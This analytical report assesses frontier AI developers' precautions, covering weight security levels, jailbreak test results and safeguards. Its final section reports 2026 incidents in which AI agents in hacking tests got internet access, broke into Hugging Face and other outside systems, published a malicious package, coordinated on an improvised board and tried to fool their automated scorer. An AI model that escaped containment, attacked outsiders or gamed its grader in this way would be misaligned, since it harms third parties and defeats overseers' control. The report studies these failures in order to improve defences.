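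One of the main omissions is risk tolerance, the amount of risk a company will accept. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, but its framework doesn't say what probability of such harm would be too high. None of the other frameworks combines severity with probability either, and the highest overall score for defining a tolerance is Meta's 22%. A company could publish a limit immediately, but checking a model against it would be much harder while probability estimates remain unreliable, so the limit might do little to change decisions.

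Measures against loss of control are the weakest part of risk treatment, with a median score of 6% and a high of 30%, for OpenAI. Google DeepMind says it is "actively researching approaches" for models that reach its highest level of concern. OpenAI lists properties that a safe system should have, such as being unable to carry out tasks autonomously, but sets no measurable thresholds for them. Stelling and colleagues accept that this may reflect reasonable uncertainty about an unsolved research problem. Firms can't solve it by copying one another, because none of them has a solution.

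Other gaps look easier to close. No company scores above 10% for setting numerical targets for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to give help it is meant to refuse). Companies already test their models against such attacks, so they could set a target and report whether they met it, although a bad test would make the number misleading. All twelve companies score 0% for promising to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. Making this promise would require changing a contract, perhaps with an exception for details that would help someone build a weapon.

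## How far does the security of model weights fall below published benchmarks?

Stolen weights run without most of the developer's safeguards, because the filters and misuse monitoring stay on the developer's servers. In *Security* (2025), a conference talk on data centres and model weights, Lisa Thiergart pointed out that a thief can also remove the model's safety training. The developer can't ban the thief's account or recall the copy.

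Running stolen weights costs far less than training a model. The American research organisation RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A thief also needs to know the model's architecture, but might be able to infer it from the weights. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which a model among the most capable of its time had already leaked irreversibly.

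Weights are easier to guard than many of a company's other secrets. They can take up terabytes, which makes copying them slow and easier to notice, and most people who use a model at work don't need access to its full weights. A new training method might fit into a few lines of code or an engineer's memory. A company therefore has less excuse for guarding its weights badly than for losing a good idea to a rival.

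### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts for its report *Securing AI Model Weights*, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies. Its researchers listed 38 attack vectors, or ways to get at the weights. They included a method if they found evidence of its use in real attacks, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that remain secret. The methods include exploiting unpatched software, stealing passwords, bribery, tampering with hardware and armed break-ins. Some are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

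The experts then judged how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. Eight of the 38 methods were probably beyond the three weaker classes but feasible for at least one of the two strongest. Each class has a matching security level, which describes a system that can probably withstand attackers of that class.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of the measures it adds |
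|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, regular software updates, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights on servers only, security reviews of suppliers, mandatory external reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Restricted software interfaces to the weights, approval by more than one person for sensitive actions, a programme against insider threats |
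| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, isolated storage, vetting of investors |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, strict limits on hardware and software suppliers |

The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL4 must also have everything in SL1 to SL3. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight, because some layers will fail. A strong defence against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a weak defence against another. If a company guards its main servers well but keeps a copy of the weights somewhere less secure, a thief can still steal the weights from there.

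RAND treated SL1 and SL2 as mostly ordinary good practice. SL3 takes more work, partly because the company has to defend itself against its own staff. At SL4, companies have to give up much more productivity and convenience, and may have to change their data centres. RAND called SL5 "currently not possible" in 2024 and thought companies would probably need help from the national security community. It warned that some of the work could take years.

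The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should contain, and differed over details of SL3. They disagreed much more about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The scale is therefore more reliable up to SL3 than above it. RAND also left open which level a company ought to reach, so being below SL5 doesn't by itself show that a company is doing less than is practicable.

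### Where the companies stand

Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort to prepare the industry for the highest security level. In May 2025 she estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards a solid SL3. A few of the most advanced might have started on SL4, and some others, which she didn't name, seemed to be much lower. She stressed that this was her own estimate and that companies don't state their levels publicly.

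About a year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a post in an AI policy newsletter, described the industry as "broadly equivalent" to SL3, with some measures closer to SL4. Anthropic had reported that it allowed only approved programs to run and limited how fast data could leave its network. SL4 requires hardware to enforce the limit on data transfer, whereas Anthropic enforced it at the network level. The post found some evidence of similar steps at OpenAI, but less public detail.

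The difference between the two estimates could reflect a year of steady progress, or two people judging the same evidence differently. Thiergart works with security staff at the companies, so she is probably better informed than most outsiders. She and the newsletter's author both want companies to spend more on security, which gives them some reason to emphasise the gap. Neither cites a public audit, and the reviewers for the AI Safety Index couldn't assess this spending either.

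Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, which belongs to the company's own scale despite its similar name, is meant to stop most attackers. The version that took effect in May 2025 excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, a small number of other groups with state-level resources, and some insiders with access to systems that process the weights. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic says it will maintain or improve on its ASL-3 protections.

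The second version of Google DeepMind's framework recommended security levels from SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model could do. The recommendations were for the whole industry, and Google DeepMind said its own adoption might depend on what others did. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report, objects that Google DeepMind recommended only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. SL2 isn't meant to stop criminal syndicates or insiders. Nevo adds that OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures or benchmarks even for models that would make biological or chemical attacks significantly more likely.

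Companies have good reason not to publish the details of their security, since these would help attackers. But an outside auditor could check a company against RAND's list and publish only the level it had reached. Such an audit would be much better evidence than either estimate. It wouldn't require solving any open technical problem, and the main burden would be giving the auditor access.

### Anthropic's lapses in spring 2026

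*Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts three incidents at Anthropic within two months. In March 2026, a misconfigured content management system revealed information about Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, before the company meant to announce it. Later that month, Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. In April, on the day Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, its limited release of Mythos Preview, an unauthorised group reportedly reached the model through access that the company had given to a contractor.

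None of the three incidents, as the newsletter describes them, involved the theft of weights. Someone who gets into a model through another person's access can use it, and might collect enough of its answers to train an imitation, but the weights stay on the company's servers, and the company can shut the intruder out once it notices. The incidents involved a publishing system, a software release and a contractor's access, which may have had much weaker protection than the weights did, so Anthropic could still have met SL3 where the weights were stored.

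The three lapses are better evidence about basic security. RAND had listed misconfiguration and vendors' access as attack vectors two years earlier. At SL2 it recommended training staff on configuration errors and reviewing suppliers' security, and at SL3 it expected suppliers' security to match the company's own. Anthropic could therefore have foreseen the danger, and the recommended precautions were ordinary. Without a fuller account, it is impossible to tell whether Anthropic neglected those precautions or took them and still suffered a human error. Even a careful company will sometimes misconfigure a system, but three lapses so close together make bad luck a less convincing explanation.

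Other companies have had similar trouble. The newsletter mentions a hacker who reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology. Thiergart cites an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents on chip design. In these cases too, the secrets taken were not model weights, but the Google case shows why RAND made insiders such a large part of SL3.

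### SL3 is within a company's reach

The best evidence that SL3 is practicable comes from a study of how to protect the techniques and design knowledge behind AI models. These are harder to protect than weights because they are spread across documents, conversations and people's memories. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's scale to cover them and judged level 3 "likely" to be achievable within recognisable corporate structures. They thought companies could probably begin work on it immediately. It would be surprising if a company could protect its ideas to that standard but not its weights.

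Anthropic's success in putting ASL-3 into effect is also encouraging but inconclusive, because ASL-3 did not cover some of the insiders whom SL3 is supposed to stop. Protecting weights from insiders makes them less convenient to use. Some of RAND's experts insisted that no more than a few dozen people should have authorised access to the weights, while others thought such a deep cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND's compromise is to give more people access through a narrow software interface, which lets researchers run experiments on a model but makes its weights hard to copy.

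Nevo gives two reasons to doubt that companies already protect their weights well enough, even though the weights are worth a great deal of money. A company bears only part of the harm from a theft, and it loses ground to competitors if it alone spends heavily on prevention. Reasonable practicability corrects for the first problem, because the harm H in the inequality includes harm to the public. Security measures also protect the company's own property, which makes them easier to justify because HSE subtracts a firm's gains from the cost.

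SL3 also seems more valuable than it was in 2024. The newsletter reports that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way of exploiting it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. If AI now lets criminals attack faster, the measures that stop them remove more risk. But RAND based its lists on what attackers could do in 2024 and expected their methods to improve, so a company that has implemented every SL3 measure may no longer be safe from the groups that SL3 was meant to stop.

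There is a strong case that a company still below SL3 is doing less than is practicable, because a better standard exists, other companies appear to have reached something close to it, and the cost looks bearable. Thiergart thought some companies were below SL3 in 2025, but her remark doesn't identify them or show whether they have since caught up. There is too little evidence to say that the whole industry falls short of SL3.

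### Would resisting states halt training?

SL4 would make it much harder for state-backed groups to steal weights in routine operations, and the leading countries can each carry out more than 100 of these a year. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for the whole industry once models can either replace the scarce experts needed to design new chemical or biological weapons, or automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. Anthropic says it can't commit to its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

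By recommending SL4 to everyone, Anthropic implies that the measures are worth their cost if all companies adopt them, and it says it has not committed to them because of what competitors might do. But the recommendation may be too weak for its purpose. At the research threshold, Anthropic wants to stop even users backed by "top-tier states" from causing catastrophic harm with stolen weights. On RAND's scale, SL4 stops most of those states' standard operations but not their few highest priorities, and a model that could automate research would obviously be a priority.

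Others doubt that companies can reach this standard. In online discussion of Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, one critic argued that keeping weights only on servers that could resist attacks by states would require new infrastructure, and that building it would halt a company's frontier training for months, if not years. The critic added that developers also keep weights in many internet-connected data centres to serve customers, and estimated that closing those off would cost a company 99% of its income.

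One reply was that the US government already uses Claude, Anthropic's model, to process classified information, so a secure version must be possible. The critic accepted that the government's servers are probably fairly secure, but said a thief could steal the same weights from a commercial data centre. Another commenter noted that states regularly steal classified information. A better reply was that future models used for AI research could run on protected servers without serving the public. A company would lose no sales by isolating a model it didn't sell, though it would still have to build the infrastructure.

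*Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes a version of this. Companies would start with internal models that are riskier than anything they have released, such as models without safety training, and protect them against at least the attackers SL4 is meant to stop. This would limit the disruption and let companies test stricter security before extending it. It wouldn't help much with a dangerous model a company intends to sell, because the weights would have to leave the isolated network on release.

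The critic's estimate of months or years may be right, but the critic gave no cost study to support it. The critic also treated resistance to states as a single goal, whereas RAND distinguishes between resisting states' routine operations and resisting their top-priority ones. A company can adopt many SL4 measures one at a time, and Anthropic has apparently adopted at least one. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether each measure is practicable than to accept or reject SL4 as a whole.

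Limits on outgoing data show why even a single measure can divide experts. The time needed to copy the weights is at least

time = size of the weights ÷ maximum rate of outgoing data

Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and the hardware lets out no more than 1 megabyte per second (both figures are invented). Even if nobody noticed, a thief would need about 23 days to copy all the weights through that connection. But the same limit would allow only about 200 answers of 750 words each second, assuming six characters to a word. That might be enough for an internal research model, but a popular public service would need a much higher limit or many separate connections, each of which a thief could also use. In RAND's interviews, some experts called such limits incredibly useful and said they caused little inconvenience, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use.

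Other SL4 measures depend on suppliers. RAND's experts agreed that confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect data while a chip processes it, would be a major improvement. In mid-2024 they considered it feasible in the near term but not yet ready for production. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) found that commercial AI chips still varied in how well they supported it. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, relied on a separate processor for part of their protection, and chip makers generally didn't claim that their chips could resist physical attacks. AI companies can't be blamed for not installing chips that nobody sells, though they can press their suppliers for better ones.

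### What SL5 would require

The SL5 standard is a first draft, published in March 2026. Thiergart and colleagues plan for an attack comparable to one by a thousand experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. They want companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding they need it. Senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though they didn't necessarily endorse the result.

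Under the standard, a company would develop and use its most dangerous models on a network with no connection to the outside world. Within that network, the weights would stay in "weight enclaves", each in a single building, where only tested and approved code could run. Hardware would limit how much data could leave an enclave. To move more than that, staff would have to carry encrypted storage devices between buildings. The buildings would have shielding against electronic eavesdropping and, wherever safety codes allowed, no windows.

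These rules would slow research considerably. Engineers couldn't write and run code interactively inside an enclave. Training one model across several sites might become impossible, because the sites normally exchange large amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues list this problem among their main open questions. Companies also couldn't offer the public direct access to a model on the isolated network. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart said it was unclear whether companies could continue running models for users at all under SL5.

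Staff would face new restrictions too. The standard sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity, with background checks for everyone and closer monitoring at the higher levels. Only people at the top level could enter a protected area without an escort, and even they could not go in alone. Some staff would have to report foreign contacts and accept limits on where they could work after leaving. Thiergart warned in 2025 that American security clearances are too slow for AI companies, which employ many foreign engineers in positions that would be hard to fill. She also thought that dividing information as strictly as secret government programmes usually do would reduce productivity too much, and that few engineers would agree to move to remote data centres.

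Private background checks may not be enough against a foreign intelligence service, so Thiergart and colleagues say that companies may need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new laws. Nevo proposes that the government own the full-scale SL5 facilities and that companies help run them. He estimates the cost at tens of billions of dollars and suggests starting with small pilot sites that could run models but not train them from scratch.

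Suppose such a facility cost $30 billion over ten years and protected against a catastrophe that would do $100 billion of damage. With the disproportion factor D at 1, it would have to lower the yearly probability of that catastrophe by three percentage points to be worth its cost. If the damage were $1 trillion, 0.3 points would be enough. These invented figures leave out the harm from slower research, and the benefit would shrink if a rival gave comparable weights away. Nobody can estimate the probabilities that precisely, so the inequality can't show that a company ought to build such a facility alone, and the need for government help suggests that it couldn't.

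Preparing for SL5 is much cheaper than operating at that level, and companies can start now. Chip makers need years to develop new security features, so companies have to state their requirements before a chip's design is final. Shielding is also easier to build into a new data centre than to add later. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise advise any company that might eventually need the top two levels to identify and plan the slowest parts immediately.

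Thiergart and colleagues designed the standard mainly for a company close to fully automating its AI research, and they note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that, on the default path, the industry probably won't reach SL5 before AI research becomes automated.

Some companies have begun to prepare. Anthropic's July policy promises "moonshot" research into protection against the best-resourced attackers, and staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have helped with the standard. A company that has done none of this would find it hard to argue that preparation was impracticable. A company could show that it had prepared by publishing which chip features it has asked suppliers for and which planned data centres could later meet SL5.

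## Do attacks succeed against every leading model?

Most people who want to misuse a frontier model can open an account and try a jailbreak, without stealing the model's weights. Someone planning an attack would have many questions, so researchers look mainly for universal jailbreaks, which can be reused and work on most harmful requests in a domain. Each study sets its own cut-off for "most".

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, covers two years of its tests in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its staff found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested, although some systems took much longer to break than others. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's results, Davies (2025) compared two models released six months apart. The team needed about 10 minutes to break the earlier model and 7 hours to break the later one.

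The time needed to find a jailbreak also depends on what the attacker wants. For one model, the team needed about 5 hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Davies attributed the difference to companies' dedicated work on a narrow set of dangerous requests. More capable models were hardly any harder to break, with capability accounting for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Dedicated work can apparently make a model more resistant, but companies can't expect greater capability alone to do so.

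The UK AI Security Institute has continued to jailbreak newer models. In February 2026, it announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Penligent, a security vendor, reports that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, which describes the model's safety tests, disclosed more such attacks. The institute had found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks before release, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. None of the posts that the institute's red team had listed by 23 November 2026 appears to update the times that Davies gave. By OpenAI's own assessment, GPT-6 Astra, which it launched in September, is significantly more robust than its predecessor.

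This record shows that none of the models is secure against a skilled and patient attacker, but it doesn't show that any developer could have done better.

The institute's testers can also be much better equipped than an ordinary criminal. OpenAI gave them its internal policies on biological misuse, unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, and versions of its models with some protections removed. It also switched off some defences so that they could test others separately. This access helps a company find flaws before criminals do, but it makes the testers' hours a poor guide to how long an outsider would need.

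Counting failures across more models doesn't show whether better safeguards are possible either. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) covers a study in which Tech Against Terrorism, a London research group, put 627 requests that a terrorist might make to 134 models. All but two gave useful help. Yet users who declared that they were terrorists got a usable answer just under 2% of the time, so a model could apparently fail the test while refusing most requests. Researchers instead need to try the same attacks on several models and see whether some models resist them.

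### Four models under the same attacks

The AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI published such a comparison in July 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four flagship models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5.

The researchers assembled 1,500 attacks from 67 building blocks, most of them adapted from published research, code repositories and online forums. A program combined the blocks at random to make 1,000 of the attacks, and an experienced red-teamer, someone who attacks systems to find their flaws, chose the combinations for the other 500. An attacker could reuse each attack with any harmful request.

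The researchers wrote 360 requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half asked for technical details with little legitimate use and were reviewed by outside specialists. The other half were openly harmful. Running every attack with every request would have cost too much, so the researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. If it succeeded on at least half, they tried it on 24 more. If it again succeeded on at least half, they ran it on all 72. They called an attack universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72.

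An answer counted as a success only if it passed three automated graders, which checked that it complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained enough harmful detail. People also labelled 600 answers. By their labels, the graders counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones, so the success counts are more likely to be too low than too high.

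| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000, if one exists |

When an expert chose the combinations, 77% of the attacks on Grok and 46% of those on Gemini were universal in at least one domain. The expert mostly found more of the same weaknesses and did best where random attacks had already done best.

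The results for Claude and GPT don't look like luck. No universal jailbreak was found for their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, either. The researchers also put the two newer models at a slight disadvantage by first screening them at a medium reasoning setting, since models are generally harder to jailbreak when they reason for longer.

The averages of $58 and $278 are what FAR.AI spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. FAR.AI also estimated the cost for an attacker who stops at the first success, adjusting for attacks that are near-copies of one another. Excluding biology, this was $102 to $206 per domain for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini. Both estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a real attacker would spend.

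The researchers' cost estimates list no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models. The detailed results don't support the claim in FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok in every domain. The expert-guided attacks included ten universal jailbreaks in biology against the older Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, the newer model did about as badly as the older one or worse. xAI seems to have strengthened its defences in biology, where the institute had found other companies concentrating theirs.

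The automated graders missed a third of the successful attacks in biology, which may explain part of the result there. If they missed a third of the successes for every attack, even one that always worked would score only 67%, below the 75% cut-off. The misses can't have been that uniform, since the graders passed ten attacks on Grok 4.3, but the zeros in biology are less certain than those elsewhere. Grading errors probably don't explain the results for Claude and GPT, because people checked 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and found no successful jailbreak after a second review.

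### What the $14,000 figure means

FAR.AI couldn't calculate an average cost for a model on which it found nothing, so it estimated a minimum. Suppose a share p of all the possible attacks would work. The chance that n random attacks all fail is then

(1 − p)ⁿ

If n random attacks all fail, we can be 95% confident that the share of such attacks that would work is no more than about 3 ÷ n. For 1,000 failed attacks, that is about three in every 1,000, so someone drawing from the same pool would have to try at least 330 or so, on average, to find one that works. FAR.AI combined this kind of limit with the cost of testing each attack to get a figure of about $14,200 for finding a working attack.

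The $14,200 minimum depends on how long FAR.AI kept looking. A model that nobody could ever break would get the same figure, and ten times as many failed attacks would raise it about tenfold. It also applies only to someone who searches as FAR.AI did, since a different kind of attack might be cheaper. FAR.AI's description of the spread between the models as more than a hundredfold is true of Grok but not of Gemini, since the minimum is only about 50 times Gemini's average. In biology, all four models get the same minimum, so the test can't rank them there.

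All 1,500 attacks were static, meaning FAR.AI fixed each one in advance and didn't adjust it to the model's answers. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because these cost much more to run. They expect adaptive attacks to work particularly well against the strongest models, where static ones tend to stop making progress. They also tested the models only in conversation, whereas the institute's jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 kept working throughout long cybersecurity tasks.

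This explains how the institute could keep breaking GPT-5.6 before launch while FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had already blocked the attacks that the institute reported, and FAR.AI didn't try the methods most likely to find new ones. Static tests can show that a model is easy to break, but not that it is safe.

### A floor made from existing defences

FAR.AI's comparison, unlike the institute's record, still supports the conclusion that better safeguards were possible. Claude and GPT withstood attacks that broke Gemini and Grok hundreds of times, so two companies were already running better safeguards in commercial products. The companies behind Gemini and Grok therefore can't attribute their results to the general insecurity of language models.

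Timm and colleagues turned this into a benchmark called the Minimal Standard. To meet it, a developer must deploy safeguards good enough that no known or easily discovered version of the listed attacks can reliably get usable help from its model, in any of the five domains. A developer can meet it with defences that are publicly documented and that several frontier developers already use. FAR.AI recommends several layers, so that one can stop what another misses:

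- filters that check what goes into the model and what comes out
- monitoring of the model's reasoning and of its internal signals
- training that makes the model put its developer's rules above a user's instructions
- tests that combine several attacks.

Like the peer ceiling, the Minimal Standard requires companies to match their rivals, but it is based on how products behaved under attack rather than on written promises. The bar is deliberately low, so adaptive attacks may still succeed against a model that meets it. A model that fails has a weakness that at least two competitors have dealt with.

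FAR.AI infers that the resistance comes from layered defences that Anthropic and OpenAI have improved for more than a year. Anthropic deployed its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI deployed several layers of defence with ChatGPT Agent that July. FAR.AI didn't switch the defences off one at a time to see which mattered, but its explanation is plausible and fits Davies's finding that resistance has little to do with capability. Even so, a rival that installed the same kinds of filters might not get the same results at once.

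In early 2025, a company could reasonably have doubted that such defences would work. Even Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI and has studied attacks on AI systems for a decade, was fairly pessimistic until recently, according to the Cognitive Revolution podcast interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* But by July 2026, Google DeepMind and xAI had had about a year to learn from working examples.

Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, replied that FAR.AI's results aren't a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety and security, because jailbreaks differ in severity. He added that the company tests its models extensively and uses several layers of protection. Shah is right about the limits of the test. Timm and colleagues checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were accurate or how much they would help an attacker, so some of Gemini's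 249 universal jailbreaks might produce plausible but wrong answers. Timm and colleagues doubt that such errors would offer much protection, citing recent research in which jailbroken frontier models kept their abilities.

But his objection doesn't explain the difference between the companies, because the researchers gave all four models the same requests and graded the answers the same way. They found no universal jailbreak of any severity for two of the models.

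A common severity scale would help with Shah's concern, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, has drafted one. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the draft scores a jailbreak from zero to three on each of four measures: how much ability an attacker gains, how many kinds of task the jailbreak works on, how easy it is to discover, and how easy it is to use. The forum was taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advised against relying on the draft before then.

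The forum gives the most weight to how much ability an attacker gains beyond what they could already get elsewhere, including from other models. That makes sense for deciding which flaw to fix first, but it has the same baseline problem that Koessler and colleagues identified when it is used to judge a company's precautions. If attackers can easily jailbreak both Gemini and Grok to get the same help, each company could rate the jailbreak of its own model as adding nothing.

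Google DeepMind has released newer models since the test. iAfrica reports that one of them, Gemini 4 Argon, did best in Gray Swan's tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. Attacks on it succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time. Resisting these attacks is a different task from refusing a user who wants to build a weapon, so the result doesn't show that Google DeepMind has fixed the weaknesses FAR.AI found, but it makes it less likely that the company lacks the skill to fix them. Gray Swan also found that models' safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure, so newer models haven't solved the problem.

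### The price of a classifier

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that uses classifiers to check a model's inputs and outputs against written rules about what is harmful. The classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points, or about one extra refusal in every 260 requests.

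A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presented a system that needs less computing. A light check screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a second check that uses more computing. The system used a fortieth of the computing that the team's own full-strength version needed, and Anthropic put the overhead at about 1%. It refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

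The lower overhead greatly strengthens the case for requiring classifiers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company spends $5 billion a year on running its models and wants to prevent a catastrophe that would do $100 billion of damage. At the 2025 overhead, classifiers would cost about $1.2 billion a year. With the disproportion factor D at 1, they would have to lower the yearly probability of the catastrophe by 1.2 percentage points to justify that cost, which is a lot for one safeguard. At a 1% overhead, they would cost $50 million a year and would have to lower the probability by only 0.05 percentage points.

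These sums leave out engineers' time and the business a company loses when it refuses harmless requests. Anthropic's figures also come from classifiers built mainly to stop help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filters for cyberattacks would probably refuse more legitimate requests, because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers. FAR.AI's test didn't measure such refusals. All 360 of its requests were harmful, so a model that refused everything would have had a perfect score.

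Stronger safeguards may not always mean more refusals, though. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* claims that the model handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. If independent tests confirmed this, it would weaken the argument that a more resistant model must be less useful.

The benefit of better filters on Gemini and Grok is harder to estimate than the cost. It depends partly on how much a model helps an attacker, and partly on where else the attacker can get that help. Davies found open-weight models about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. The National reports that Tech Against Terrorism tested 13 modified copies of models with their safeguards removed, and all 13 failed. Better filters on Gemini and Grok would not affect those copies, but they would keep an attacker from getting help that only the most capable models can give, provided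 every company with such a model had comparable defences.

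## What did the 2026 incidents show about precautions not taken?

In 2026, several frontier developers lost control of their own models while testing how well the models could hack. The models broke into outsiders' computer systems, although nobody had told them to attack anything beyond the test. OpenAI and Anthropic then published detailed accounts and changed their practices within weeks, so readers can compare what the two companies did afterwards with what they had known and done before.

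### How the models got out

The largest case was OpenAI's. In July, the company was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on tasks that involved attacking flawed software. The models ran as agents, which work through a task with little supervision, and had no direct internet access. According to OpenAI's August report, the agents exploited previously unknown flaws in a service that supplied them with software, and had internet access from 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories.

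OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, study the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on a message board the agents had improvised, though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 joined the attack. Its main purpose seems to have been to find out how the test's automated scorer worked, so that the agents could fool it.

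OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. After reviewing 141,006 test runs, Anthropic reported three incidents on 30 July and later found a fourth. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

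| Company | Date | Setting | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2026 | Its own hacking tests | Unknown flaws in a software service gave the models a way past network controls |
| Anthropic | Four incidents, the earliest in January 2026; three disclosed on 30 July | Tests by the contractor Irregular | A misconfiguration left internet access open |
| OpenAI | Disclosed on 4 August | Test by Irregular | A misconfiguration left internet access open |
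| Meta | Disclosed in early August | Test by Irregular | The same problem as in Anthropic's case |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Late July | Tests by the UK AI Security Institute | The institute allowed internet access, and the models went beyond their permitted targets |

Two more cases reportedly belong with these. Google confirmed in September that one of its Gemini models had reached an outside system in May. The other case, in June, involved Australia's Medicare portal.

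### One contractor, several companies

Much of the table describes a single mistake. Irregular, a security-testing company, ran the tests in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI reached real targets. CyberScoop reported that Irregular has acknowledged giving the models internet access unintentionally. A spokesperson said the Meta incident arose from the same problem Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier, according to EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the internet access in Anthropic's tests to a misunderstanding between the company and its partner.

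Failures at three companies that shared a contractor are therefore weaker evidence of industry-wide carelessness than three unrelated failures would be. But hiring a contractor doesn't relieve a developer of responsibility for a model it has handed over with its hacking safeguards switched off. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks its partners to verify before every test that the environment is sealed. It could surely have asked for this check earlier, since Irregular had always intended to isolate the tests. Anthropic's own lapse in March had also shown the danger of misconfiguration.

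The delay in noticing is harder to excuse. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, points out in a letter to Anthropic that an April incident went undetected for about three months and that Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The January incident took even longer to find. Anthropic already had the transcripts, and it found the first three cases within about a week of starting to look. Before that, it had generally run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts from high-risk tests after the tests ended.

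The UK AI Security Institute was much quicker. OpenAI (2026) reported that the institute's tests began on 25 July, its security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. The institute may have been unusually alert so soon after OpenAI's disclosure. Even so, its response shows that a tester could catch this kind of behaviour in days with ordinary network monitoring.

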